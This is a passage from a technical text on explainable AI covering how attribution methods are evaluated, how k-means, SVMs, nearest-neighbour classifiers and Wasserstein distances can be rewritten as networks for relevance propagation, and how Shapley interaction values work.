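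The search builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. It was tested on a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews and compared with standard methods, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for slightly altered inputs.

| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency |
|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.649 |
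| SHAP | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.218 |
| Random scores | 0.006 |

Zhou and Shah looked for signs that the search had gamed the test and found few. The search also did well on average on measures it had not optimised. They found no strong evidence that it exploited quirks of the model, and they recommend using it.

Their stronger objection to ranking methods is that any method can win some test, because someone can always score explanations by how close they are to that method's output. A less artificial example is a test that deletes only the top-ranked word and checks whether the decision changes. Occlusion is provably the best method on this test, but the test is not very informative for the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where no single deletion would change the decision. Before trusting a ranking from a removal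 test, one should therefore check how closely the removal procedure resembles the winning method.

### Pictures with a known answer

Other tests leave the input unchanged and check where the relevance falls. In the "pointing game", an explanation succeeds if its highest-scoring pixel lies on the labelled object. Arras and colleagues note that always choosing the centre of the image does well, because photographers tend to put the object there. The model may also have used something other than the object, in which case a faithful explanation can fail the test. A perfectly faithful heatmap of the horse classifier would fail because its highest-scoring pixel would be on the copyright tag.

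Arras and colleagues tried to remove both problems with CLEVR-XAI, a set of 10,000 computer-generated pictures. Each shows three to ten simple shapes at random positions on a plain grey surface. A network receives a picture with a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Only one object matters for each of the 39,761 simple questions, and the rendering software records exactly which pixels belong to it. The network answered 98.2% of these questions correctly, so it presumably used the right object.

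The main measure, relevance mass accuracy, is the share of all relevance that falls on that object. Among correctly answered questions, LRP averaged 0.85, integrated gradients 0.71, the plain gradient 0.49 and gradient times input 0.43. The best LRP set-up used the z⁺ rule in the hidden layers and a rule for bounded pixels in the first layer, as recommended in deep Taylor decomposition. The integrated gradients score depended heavily on the baseline, falling from 0.71 with the average colour of the training images to 0.27 with a black image.

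These numbers are best cases. Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and ten ways of combining the scores of a pixel's three colour channels, then reported whichever did best on the benchmark itself. They disclose this, but a user with a new model has no such benchmark to tune on. The best ways of combining the channels also squared the scores, which makes a heatmap look more concentrated. For example, if one pixel on the object scores 3 and one pixel off it scores 1, the object has 75% of the relevance before squaring and 90% after.

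To check that the network really used the object, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which nobody can answer without looking at the object. The three best methods improved by no more than 0.02, so the assumption seems sound for simple questions. It is less clear for the 100,000 complex questions, which involve comparing, counting and spatial relations. There was no unique way to define the relevant objects for these, so the researchers made three different masks for each question, and the known answer depends on a judgement about which objects are relevant.

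### The right object for any answer

The strong result for z⁺ was surprising because, by the argument about rank-one matrices, the heatmaps this rule produces in a deep network should hardly depend on the later layers. Sixt and Landgraf trained a network of the same design, with an accuracy of 93.47%, and compared 1,000 heatmaps under three conditions. They explained the correct answer, a wrong answer of the same type (such as "sphere" instead of "cube"), and the correct answer to a different question about the picture.

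The relevance moved to other regions when the question was changed, but showed no visible difference when the answer was changed. Sixt and Landgraf attribute this to the network's design. Its image layers produce an 8 by 8 grid, and the network pairs every grid position with every other and attaches a summary of the question to each pair. Because the question enters before the later layers, it can guide the heatmap to the right object even if the rule ignores what those layers do with the question.

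An unchanged heatmap may be correct here, since the evidence for "cube" and the evidence against "sphere" lie on the same object. But it shows the user only which object the network used, not why it answered "cube". A mass accuracy of 0.85 is therefore good evidence that the method can find the object, but almost no evidence that it can explain the choice of answer.

Another way to get a known answer is to build it into the model. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses models with planted triggers, which are input patterns that change the model's output. A faithful attribution should highlight the trigger. This deliberately recreates the example of the horse and the watermark. A compact pattern is again the easy case.

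### Scrambling the model

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the heatmap. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. Many attribution methods produced heatmaps that changed surprisingly little. Some researchers proposed discarding any method that did badly on this test.

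Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defended some of the methods that had done badly, including LRP, which most of them had helped to develop. They compared this test with a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies. The rankings nearly reversed, with LRP and guided backpropagation doing worse than gradient methods when the researchers scrambled the model but clearly better when they blurred the image.

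Binder and colleagues trace part of this gap to the similarity measure. The usual one, the structural similarity index, multiplies a term for average brightness by a term for how the two heatmaps vary together:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of heatmaps A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both heatmaps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole term. A "method" that printed fresh random numbers every time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which probably helps gradient methods on this test.

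Scrambling the upper layers also leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't use it, so by the null player axiom its relevance score should stay near zero whatever happens to the upper weights. Strongly active neurons also tend to stay influential. If two groups of neurons are the same size and one has activations at least ten times those of the other, Binder and colleagues' formula implies that random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution in at most about 3% of cases. In ResNet-34, where skip connections carry signals around a layer, scrambling one layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes correlated with the originals. A faithful heatmap should therefore stay similar too.

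Binder and colleagues still accept that an explanation has to respond to the model's weights, but they conclude that the test can only be passed or failed, and that a bigger change in the heatmap doesn't mean a better method. This seems right, and it invalidates many rankings. It doesn't justify using z⁺ in every layer, though, because the argument against doing so relies on matrix multiplication, not on a similarity index. They also doubt that scrambling the upper layers corresponds to any practical use of a trained model, but Sixt and Landgraf's example of retraining the last layers for a new task comes fairly close.

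### Why the axioms don't pick a winner

Explanation methods can be checked against axioms without test images or altered models, and this rules out some of them. Single-feature occlusion violates conservation, and adding features in one fixed order violates symmetry.

Conservation also helps catch numerical errors. Integrated gradients replaces a continuous average of slopes with a finite number of steps, and too few steps give inaccurate scores. For each image, Arras and colleagues increased the number of steps from 300 to as many as 30,000 until the scores summed to within 1% of the correct total, and discarded images that never met this threshold.

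But very different attributions can add up to the same total. Consider again the model that returns the larger of two positive inputs. One network computes it as max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and another as x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁). They give the same output for every positive input. For the input (2, 1) and a baseline of zero, the attributions are:

| Method | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, either network | 1.5 | 0.5 |
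| Integrated gradients, either network | 2 | 0 |
| z⁺ rule, first network | 1 | 1 |
| z⁺ rule, second network | 2 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 2, but symmetry distinguishes some of them. At (1, 1), where the model treats both inputs alike, the z⁺ rule gives the whole output to x₂ in the first network and to x₁ in the second. Someone who wants the function explained will call this a defect, but someone who wants the computation explained may not mind, because the two networks reach the answer by different steps.

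Axioms can't settle that disagreement, because people have to decide what to explain before they can say which axioms should hold. Shapley's uniqueness proof doesn't help, because it applies only after they have chosen to explain a value function rather than the network's layers.

### Do attributions help people?

A method could do well on all these tests and still be useless to the person looking at the heatmap. For *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) recruited 455 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw 16 images with heatmaps from LRP, LIME or Grad-CAM (a method that produces coarse heatmaps from a network's last convolutional layer) and judged whether the classifier's prediction was right.

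Participants were correct 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance, but their average confidence was 73%. More than half had described their experience with explainable AI as intermediate or advanced. The detailed results suggest that participants accepted about 70% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones, so they mostly trusted the classifier whatever the heatmap showed. Different colour schemes made no significant difference to accuracy. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the heatmaps helped a little, did nothing or did harm. This was also a brief online survey, and experts who know the images well might do better.

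Studies of decision-making usually give people a model's prediction and ask them to make the final decision. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of such studies. On average, people given both a prediction and an explanation did better than people with no support, but only slightly better than people given the prediction alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference by itself.

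*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with heatmaps, similarly found that the AI's accuracy strongly influenced the results, while factors related to the explanations had surprisingly little effect. If so, much of the effort spent choosing between attribution methods may make no practical difference to the people who see the heatmaps, though the choice can still matter to engineers who use the scores in other ways.

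Some experiments are more encouraging. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports the benefit stated in its title. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training judged radiology reports more accurately when an explanation accompanied the AI's suggestion. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two controlled studies and found that in one, on spotting deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably improved people's accuracy. It also estimated that people who made full use of the information in the text that an explanation might reveal could gain roughly 10% for deceptive texts and 15% for judging the sentiment of reviews, compared with working with the prediction alone.

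People may need practice to get that benefit. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed 370 effects from 74 studies. They compared people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, and measured the difference in standard deviations. This is a harder standard than beating an unaided person, and a negative result doesn't mean that the explanations did harm.

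| Condition | Number of effects | Difference | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback here means telling people the correct answer after each case, so that they can learn when to trust the AI. The typical study gave none and was a single session of about 30 cases without practice. With both explanations and feedback, people and AI together may do better than either alone, but the interval includes zero and the estimate is based on only 24 effects, from many kinds of explanation. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain why results differed with and without feedback.

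## How can models that are not neural networks be explained?

LRP needs a network's layers, and gradient methods need an output that changes smoothly with the input. Many models in science and industry have neither. A clustering algorithm only sorts data into groups, and a nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the most similar past cases, so its output stays constant and then jumps as the input changes. These models need checking too, since Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that Clever Hans effects are widespread in models that learn without labels.

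One option is to treat the model as a black box and apply SHAP. This is slow, and it can miss the evidence altogether if the model outputs only a label. For example, a clustering might have three groups, with centres at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2). A point at (1, 0) belongs to the first group because that centre is the nearest. If SHAP replaces missing features with the average of the three centres, (4/3, 2/3), the point stays in the first group whether its first feature, its second or both are missing. Every coalition of features has the same value, so both Shapley values are zero.

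Neuralization instead uses the model's own structure, as TreeSHAP does for decision trees. It rewrites the model algebraically as an equivalent neural network so that LRP can be applied.

### k-means as a two-layer network

k-means is a popular clustering algorithm that assigns each point to the group with the nearest centre. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, start by comparing squared distances. Let μ_c be the centre of the point's own group and μₖ the centre of a rival group. The point is closer to its own centre if the following difference is positive:

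hₖ = ‖x − μₖ‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖².

Both distances contain the term ‖x‖², which cancels, so the difference is linear in x:

hₖ = wₖ · x + bₖ, with wₖ = 2(μ_c − μₖ) and bₖ = ‖μₖ‖² − ‖μ_c‖².

The first layer of the network has one such linear unit for each rival group. The second layer takes the smallest hₖ, and the point belongs to group c if this minimum is positive. The weights come directly from the centres, so the network needs no training.

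The minimum also has a meaning in terms of probability. Suppose the probability of belonging to a group is proportional to exp(−β × squared distance), where β controls how sharply it falls. The log-odds of belonging to group c, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other groups together, are then

log [P(c) / (1 − P(c))] = −log Σₖ exp(−βhₖ),

where the sum runs over the rivals. The right-hand side is β times a "soft minimum" of the hₖ, which approaches the ordinary minimum as β grows.

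For the point (1, 0), the rival at (4, 0) has w = (−8, 0) and b = 16, so h = −8 + 16 = 8. The rival at (0, 2) has w = (0, −4) and b = 4, so h = 4. The evidence for the point's group is the smaller value, 4. The soft minimum with β = 1 is almost the same, 3.98.

To divide the 4 units between the features, Kauffmann and colleagues use the midpoint between the two centres as the reference point. For the rival at (0, 2), the midpoint is (0, 1), where h is zero. Each feature's score is its distance from the midpoint times its weight:

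R₁ = (1 − 0) × 0 = 0,

R₂ = (0 − 1) × (−4) = 4.

All the evidence goes to the second feature, which makes sense because the two centres differ only in that feature. Gradient times input would give both features zero, because the first has no weight and the second has a value of zero, leaving all the evidence in the bias. Shifting the whole dataset sideways would also change those scores, but not the midpoint scores.

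A strict minimum makes the explanation change abruptly when another rival becomes the nearest. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore share the evidence among the rivals in proportion to exp(−βhₖ), so that the nearest ones get most of it. They set β to 1 divided by the average evidence over the dataset. If that average is 4, the rival at (0, 2) gets 2.92 units and the rival at (4, 0) gets 1.08. The rival at (4, 0) differs from the point's own group only in the first feature, so the final scores are 1.08 for the first feature and 2.92 for the second, which still add up to 4.

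With only two groups, the scores equal Shapley values with the midpoint as baseline. With more groups, this equivalence doesn't hold in general.

Users can also look at the relevance that passes through each rival cluster separately. In an earlier version of the paper, Kauffmann and colleagues built one cluster of images for each handwritten digit. Two empty areas at the left edge of a 3 counted as evidence for its cluster, because filling them in would turn it into an 8. A vertical bar distinguished a 0 from the rival cluster for 1.

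### Groups with curved boundaries

k-means can only separate groups with straight boundaries. Kernel k-means allows curved ones by representing each group with several points, called support vectors, instead of one centre. Kauffmann and colleagues define the distance to a group as a soft minimum of the distances to its support vectors. The resulting network has four layers:

1. For each pair of support vectors, uᵢ from the point's own group and uⱼ from a rival, a linear unit computes ‖x − uⱼ‖² − ‖x − uᵢ‖².
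2. A soft maximum over the group's own support vectors picks out the closest ones.
3. A soft minimum over the rival's support vectors picks out the most threatening ones.
4. A minimum over the rivals gives the evidence.

A point belongs to the group that contains its nearest support vector. The network reproduces this decision exactly, but it matches standard kernel k-means only if the groups are about equally spread out.

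The earlier version of the paper also gives a smaller network that computes the same output. Its first layer calculates the distances, and later layers compare them. Kauffmann and colleagues call this network "naive" because its first layer isn't linear, so no neuron represents a direction from a rival towards the point's own group. The improved network has such directions but needs many more neurons. With 10 support vectors per group, each rival needs 100 linear units, and they advise against using many more than 10 support vectors per group. The same model can therefore be neuralized in different ways, and LRP scores can depend on which network is used, just as the z⁺ scores did for two networks that both computed the larger of two inputs.

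### Tests and uses of cluster explanations

Kauffmann and colleagues tested their method, neuralization, on 16 clusterings. They started with an empty data point, added features in order of relevance and recorded how soon the point returned to its cluster, on a scale where 100 is best. Neuralization scored highest in 14 cases. On a wine dataset, for example, it scored 87.23, compared with 85.87 for integrated gradients and 78.36 for a random order.

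Ranking features by their squared values is much simpler and also did well. It doesn't use the clustering at all, yet it scored 85.04 on the wine data and narrowly beat neuralization on a sales dataset. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method has captured how the clustering works. The gap between the two methods was larger for some clusterings built on deep networks. When photographs were clustered into ten groups, for example, neuralization scored 85.76 and squared values scored 68.54.

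The comparison also depends on the reference point. In the earlier tests on digits, integrated gradients and one other method did better than neuralization when they started from an optimised reference point. Those tests replaced removed pixels with values from the same point, which probably favoured the two methods. In the later tests, integrated gradients started from the origin and mostly did worse than neuralization.

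Explanations can also show whether a cluster makes sense. One clustering of messages from 20 online discussion groups scored only 32% on a standard index of agreement with the groups' own labels. Even a model of the same type fitted to the correct labels reached only 45%. Two messages in one cluster came from a Windows group and a for-sale group, so they counted as a mismatch on the index. But both were about versions of software, and the explanation highlighted "version", "DOS" and "windows" in them. This example shows why the index alone could mislead, though a few selected messages can't show that the whole clustering is good.

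Wand, Heßler and Kamps (2022) applied the method to the US stock market in *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500*. They grouped 249 companies into ten sectors and calculated the 45 correlations between sectors over moving windows of 40 trading days. They then used k-means to divide the period from 1992 to 2012 into eight market states. For each state, they chose the correlation that most often had the highest relevance. Neural networks trained on only these eight correlations predicted the market state correctly 89.5% of the time, and networks trained on eight correlations picked at random from the rest did noticeably worse. The chosen correlations therefore contain most of the information needed to identify a state, but this doesn't show that their sectors caused the market to change state.

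### Why an outlier needs a different network

Neuralization began with anomaly detection. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, 2018) explained one-class support vector machines, which learn what normal data look like and flag everything else. The model's score for a point, g(x), is a weighted sum of the point's similarities to the support vectors. The score is high for normal points and approaches zero for anomalies.

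This makes g a poor quantity to explain. Suppose there is one support vector with a weight of 1, and similarity falls with distance d as exp(−d²). At a distance of 3 the score is about 0.0001, and at a distance of 4 it is about 0.0000001. The second point is much more unusual, but its score is only about 0.0001 lower. The researchers explain −log g instead, which is 9 for the first point and 16 for the second.

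With several support vectors, −log g becomes a soft minimum over distances. A point is an outlier only if it is far from all the support vectors, so being close to any one of them makes it normal. The researchers therefore recommend explaining a normal point by showing which support vectors it resembles, and an outlier by showing which features make it different.

To explain an outlier, the method first divides its score among the support vectors, giving the most to the nearest, and then divides each distance among the features. The second step uses integrated gradients because a first-order Taylor expansion at the support vector would give every feature a score of zero, as it did for x₁² + x₂² at the origin. With integrated gradients, a feature that differs from the support vector by 4 contributes 16, and one that doesn't differ contributes nothing.

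### Support vector machines and nearest neighbours

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, extended the approach to two common classifiers. A support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel compares a new case with support vectors from two classes. Let A be the case's total weighted similarity to the positive support vectors and B the same total for the negative ones. The SVM also has a constant, which can be included in A or B, depending on which class it favours. The output is f = A − B, and the SVM classifies the case as positive if f is above zero.

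Bley and colleagues replace f with a network of three layers:

1. For each pair of support vectors, uᵢ from the positive class and uⱼ from the negative class, a linear unit computes zᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · (x − mᵢⱼ) + bᵢⱼ. Here wᵢⱼ = 2(uᵢ − uⱼ), mᵢⱼ is the midpoint between the two, and bᵢⱼ accounts for their different weights in the SVM.
2. A soft maximum combines the units over the positive support vectors.
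3. A soft minimum combines the results over the negative support vectors.

The output of these layers simplifies to g = (1/γ) log(A/B), where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Both f and g are positive exactly when A is greater than B, so they have the same decision boundary, but their values differ. If A = 0.02 and B = 0.01, then f = 0.01. For a case further from all the data, with A = 0.0002 and B = 0.0001, f falls to 0.0001. With γ = 1, g is 0.69 in both cases. An explanation of g therefore explains how strongly one class outweighs the other, not the SVM's output f.

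A k-nearest-neighbour classifier takes a majority vote among the k closest training examples. If k is 5, a class needs three votes to win, so the positive class wins exactly when its third-closest example is nearer than the negative class's third-closest example. The rewritten model outputs the difference between these two squared distances. It uses the same kind of pairs as the SVM network, but its upper layers select the example with the right rank instead of taking a soft maximum and minimum.

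On the way back, both methods give each positive example a weight pᵢ and each negative example a weight pⱼ. In an SVM, the most similar support vectors get the largest weights. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the recommended setting gives equal weights to the k closest examples of each class. The score of each feature is then

R = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢpⱼ × w × (x − ηm),

where w, x and m are the values of wᵢⱼ, the input and the midpoint for that feature. The parameter η, between 0 and 1, sets the reference point. With η = 0 this is the origin, and the result is gradient times input on the rewritten model. With η = 1 it is the midpoint. The score then has a simple meaning: it is the feature's average squared distance from the negative examples minus its average squared distance from the positive ones.

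One explanation takes about as much computation as running the original classifier twice, even though 1,000 support vectors in each class make a million pairs to sum over. This is because the scores for η = 0 and η = 1 each split into separate sums over the two classes, and every other value of η gives a weighted average of these two results.

The choice of η can change the total as well as the individual scores, so conservation doesn't generally hold. For example, suppose a classifier uses only the nearest neighbour, with a positive example at (0, 0), a negative one at (0, 2) and an input at (1, 0). These are the same numbers as in the k-means example, and g is again 4. The scores are 0 and 4 if η = 1, 0 and 3.2 if η = 0.8 (the value Bley and colleagues recommend for nearest neighbours), and both 0 if η = 0.

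### How do they compare with SHAP?

Bley and colleagues tested their explanations on 11 datasets with a version of pixel-flipping that replaces removed features with plausible values and records only whether the classification changes. Scores range from −1 to 1, and lower is better. The results below cover five of these datasets.

| Dataset | SVM: occlusion | SVM: SHAP | SVM: LRP | Neighbours: occlusion | Neighbours: SHAP | Neighbours: LRP |
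|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound images | 0.185 | 0.345 | 0.040 | 0.718 | 0.728 | 0.267 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.494 | 0.587 | 0.354 | 0.880 | 0.850 | 0.189 |
| Wine quality | 0.359 | 0.326 | 0.277 | 0.457 | 0.426 | 0.393 |
| Chemical catalysts | −0.186 | −0.040 | −0.116 | 0.559 | 0.487 | 0.369 |
| Car ratings | 0.090 | 0.023 | 0.058 | 0.222 | 0.067 | 0.111 |

Across the 11 datasets, LRP on the rewritten model was the best method for six SVMs and nine nearest-neighbour classifiers. Its lead was largest on the images, which have 784 pixels each. Removing one pixel rarely changes the vote among neighbours, so occlusion reveals little about which pixels matter. On several of the smaller tabular datasets, the differences between methods were too small to mean much.

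SHAP used only 10 random orders of features, which is very few for 784 pixels. More orders would probably have improved its results but made it even slower. SHAP was also applied to the original outputs, although it could have explained g instead, because a black-box method can explain the output of a rewritten model too. Without a test of SHAP on g, it is hard to tell how much of LRP's lead comes from the propagation rules and how much from explaining a better-behaved quantity.

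An ablation on SVMs, which adds the parts of the method one at a time, gives some indication of how much each part helps. Bley and colleagues first applied gradient times input to the original SVM, then applied it to the rewritten SVM, and finally replaced gradient times input with their own propagation rules. Rewriting the SVM improved the flipping score on every dataset, and the new rules improved the results further. Both gains were largest for SVMs with a high γ, whose output has many small peaks around the training examples. Near such a peak, the gradient often doesn't point towards the decision boundary.

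### Wine and molecules

The same researchers used their SVM explanations to study 4,894 Portuguese white wines, each with chemical measurements and a quality rating from blind tasters. An earlier analysis had shown which measurements most influenced an SVM's predictions, but not whether they raised or lowered the predicted quality. Bley and colleagues trained one nearly linear SVM and one that could fit more complex patterns, and explained their predictions only for wines not used in training.

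In the more complex SVM, moderate sugar generally raised a wine's predicted quality. When the researchers separated the wines by chloride content, this held only for wines with little chloride. In salty wines, more sugar steadily lowered the predicted quality. Acidity raised the predicted quality of sweet wines and lowered it for wines with little sugar. The researchers suggest that sugar may make salty wines taste saltier, and that sweetness and acidity balance each other. These hypotheses are reasonable, but they come from patterns in a model of existing wines, and only a tasting experiment that varies the sugar could confirm them.

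The other study predicted the dipole moment of molecules, which measures how unevenly positive and negative charge are distributed. It used kernel regression, which adds up similarities much as an SVM does but predicts a number. The researchers trained the model on thousands of molecules with the same chemical formula but different shapes, and described the shapes in two ways. One was a list of distances between atoms, grouped by the types of atom. The other was a matrix containing, for each pair of nuclei, the product of their charges divided by the distance between them.

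With both descriptions, the explanations highlighted oxygen atoms at the edge of the molecule, which agrees with basic chemistry because oxygen attracts negative charge. But the model that used the list relied mainly on long distances, while the model that used the matrix relied on short distances between heavier atoms. Dividing by distance makes nearby pairs dominate the matrix, which probably explains the difference. The model that used the list was also more accurate. Its average error on one set of molecules was 0.465 debye, compared with 0.513 for the model that used the matrix. The scores aren't shares of the predicted dipole moment in debye, because the rewriting again replaces a difference with the logarithm of a ratio.

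### Raw score or log-odds?

Neuralization can also change what is explained in an ordinary neural network. A classifier's last layer gives each class a raw score, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. In the earlier photograph of a passenger car (a railway carriage) and a locomotive, both vehicles raise the raw score for "passenger car", presumably because the network has learned that carriages often appear with locomotives.

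The log-odds of "passenger car" have the same form as the log-odds of a cluster. They are a soft minimum, over the rival classes, of the raw score for "passenger car" minus the rival's raw score. Adding this computation on top of the classifier as a small network lets LRP explain the log-odds. The locomotive then becomes evidence against "passenger car", because it raises the score for "locomotive" more than the score for "passenger car".

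A version with two classes shows the change of sign. Suppose carriage features have an activation of 2 and locomotive features an activation of 1:

| | Carriage features | Locomotive features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, "passenger car" | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 7 |
| Raw score, "locomotive" | 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 6 |
| Log-odds of "passenger car" | 4 | −3 | 1 |

The locomotive features add 1 to the raw score but subtract 3 from the log-odds. Both numbers are correct, because the first measures how much the features activate the output for this class and the second measures how much they favour this class over the others.

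Log-odds seem the better choice for understanding a decision between classes. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores. If a network added five times the locomotive activation to every class's raw score, its probabilities would stay the same. The locomotive's contribution to the raw score for "passenger car" would rise from 1 to 6, but its contribution to the log-odds would remain −3. However, log-odds depend on which classes the designers included. If the network had no class for locomotives, the locomotive could easily count in favour of "passenger car" again. An explanation based on log-odds should therefore name the main competing classes.

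### What makes two datasets different?

The Wasserstein distance measures how different two datasets are by the cheapest way to move the points of one onto the points of the other. An algorithm first decides which points to match. The distance then combines the lengths of all the moves:

W = (Σ γₖₗ × ‖xₖ − yₗ‖ᵖ)^(1/p),

where γₖₗ is the share of the data that moves from point xₖ to point yₗ, and a larger p gives more weight to long moves. The result is a single number, which doesn't show what differs between the datasets.

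*Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon, 2025) keeps the best matching between points fixed and treats the formula for the Wasserstein distance as a two-layer network. The first layer computes the distance between the points in each matched pair, and the second combines these distances. The method propagates relevance back to the pairs according to their contribution to the sum, and then to the features in which each pair's two points differ.

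For example, suppose one dataset contains the points (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the other contains (0, 1) and (17, 0). The optimal plan moves the first point by 1 along the second feature and the other by 7 along the first feature. With p = 1, the distance is the average move, 4, and the two features get scores of 3.5 and 0.5, which add up exactly to the distance. With p = 2, the distance is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, and the scores are 4.9 and 0.1, which again add up exactly.

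Naumann and colleagues used an extension of this method to compare two popular collections of face photographs, CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild. They took 10,000 images from each and converted them into lists of features with CLIP, a network trained on images and text together. The single direction in this feature space that contributed most to the distance between the collections accounted for about 26% of it. The matched photographs that contributed most showed that Labeled Faces in the Wild contains fewer young women. CLIP also represents words, so the researchers could check which words lay along the direction. They found "actresses" and the names of female celebrities at one end, and "congressman" and the names of male politicians at the other.

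In tests that kept or removed the most relevant features, the new method was usually the best or tied for the best, but its lead over occlusion was often tiny. On one dataset of robot measurements, with p = 10, it scored 8.33 and occlusion scored 8.29. In such cases, the new method's main advantage is speed, because occlusion has to find a new matching for every feature it removes.

Even a faithful explanation of the distance may not describe what really changed. Naumann and colleagues took electricity readings from two times of day, two hours apart, and compared the scores with the true changes in each feature. The method was given the two sets of readings, but not which ones came from the same day. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it reached 0.86, below the 0.90 achieved by giving every feature the same score. Matching every reading equally with every reading in the other set raised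 the method's result to 0.94. The matching with the smallest total distance had apparently paired readings from different days, which made the explanation less accurate.

### Exact decisions, approximate explanations

Rewriting an SVM preserves its decisions exactly, but the backward pass still relies on approximations. Bley and colleagues treat the weights pᵢ and pⱼ as constants, although both change with the input. They note that this approximation works best when one pair of examples dominates, or when each class is compact and the two are far apart. Sixt and Landgraf criticised the same kind of assumption in deep Taylor decomposition, where a factor is treated as constant. In kernel k-means, some relevance can reach pairs that are barely active and give no useful direction. The method discards part of this relevance, so conservation fails there too. For Wasserstein distances, the fixed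 matching is an approximation, because a change in the data could make another matching optimal.

The user also has to set several parameters, such as β for sharing relevance among rivals and η for the reference point. Bley and colleagues based their recommended values on flipping tests on 130 artificial datasets. This is better than tuning on the test data, but it still selects values that do well on the kind of test used to judge the method. For one clustering of photographs into 1,000 groups, neuralization scored 23.40, barely above the 22.98 for a random order. Kauffmann and colleagues found that neuralization would have been the best method again with a different setting in the underlying image network, but a user without such a test wouldn't know to change that setting.

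Each family of models needs its own derivation. The SVM network requires a Gaussian kernel, and some clusterings that use Student's t-distribution can't be rewritten in a similar way. Algorithms such as DBSCAN and hierarchical clustering don't assign points by distance to a centre. For these, Kauffmann and colleagues suggest fitting a kernel k-means model to the finished clusters and explaining that model instead. This loses the advantage of explaining the original model, and the substitute might hide a Clever Hans effect or introduce one. SHAP is slower and can miss evidence, but it can run on any of these models without a new derivation.

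## How can an explanation show that features act together?

A first-order explanation can't show whether a model uses two features jointly or just adds their separate effects. For the input (1, 1) and a baseline of zero, each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both the product f = x₁x₂ and the average f = (x₁ + x₂)/2.

To tell the two models apart, one can subtract the separate effects of the features from their joint effect:

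v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅).

This quantity is the pairwise interaction. For the product it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for the average it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0. A positive interaction means synergy. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, give the example of latitude and longitude, which determine an exact location only together. A negative interaction means redundancy. For the model that returns the larger of its two inputs, the interaction at (1, 1) is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because once one input is 1, the other adds nothing.

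### Main effects and interactions

With more than two features, the interaction between i and j can depend on which other features are present. The Shapley interaction index averages over these possibilities, much as the Shapley value does for single features:

I(i, j) = Σ 1 / [(d − 1) × C(d − 2, |T|)] × [v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)].

The sum runs over every coalition T that contains neither i nor j. Each possible size of T gets the same total weight, divided equally among the coalitions of that size.

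Lundberg and colleagues built SHAP interaction values on this index in their 2018 paper on tree ensembles. These values explain a prediction with a square table that has a row and a column for every feature. Each pair of features has two cells, and each cell holds half of the pair's interaction. The diagonal holds the main effects, which are each feature's Shapley value minus its halves of the interactions. The table still adds up to the difference between the prediction and the average output.

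In the example of the tree that returns a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough, the average risk is 20, and knowing only that a patient has one of the symptoms raises it to 40. The interaction is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20. Each symptom's Shapley value of 30 consists of a main effect of 20 and half the interaction, 10. In the second tree, which adds 10 points for any patient with a cough, the main effect of cough rises to 25, but the interaction stays at 20 because the extra points don't depend on fever.

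The choice of value function matters as much for interactions as it did for single features. In the earlier example, where the model is f = x₁ and a second feature always equals the first, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0 under the interventional choice and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 under the conditional choice. The negative value reflects a real redundancy between the features in the data, but the model doesn't use the second feature.

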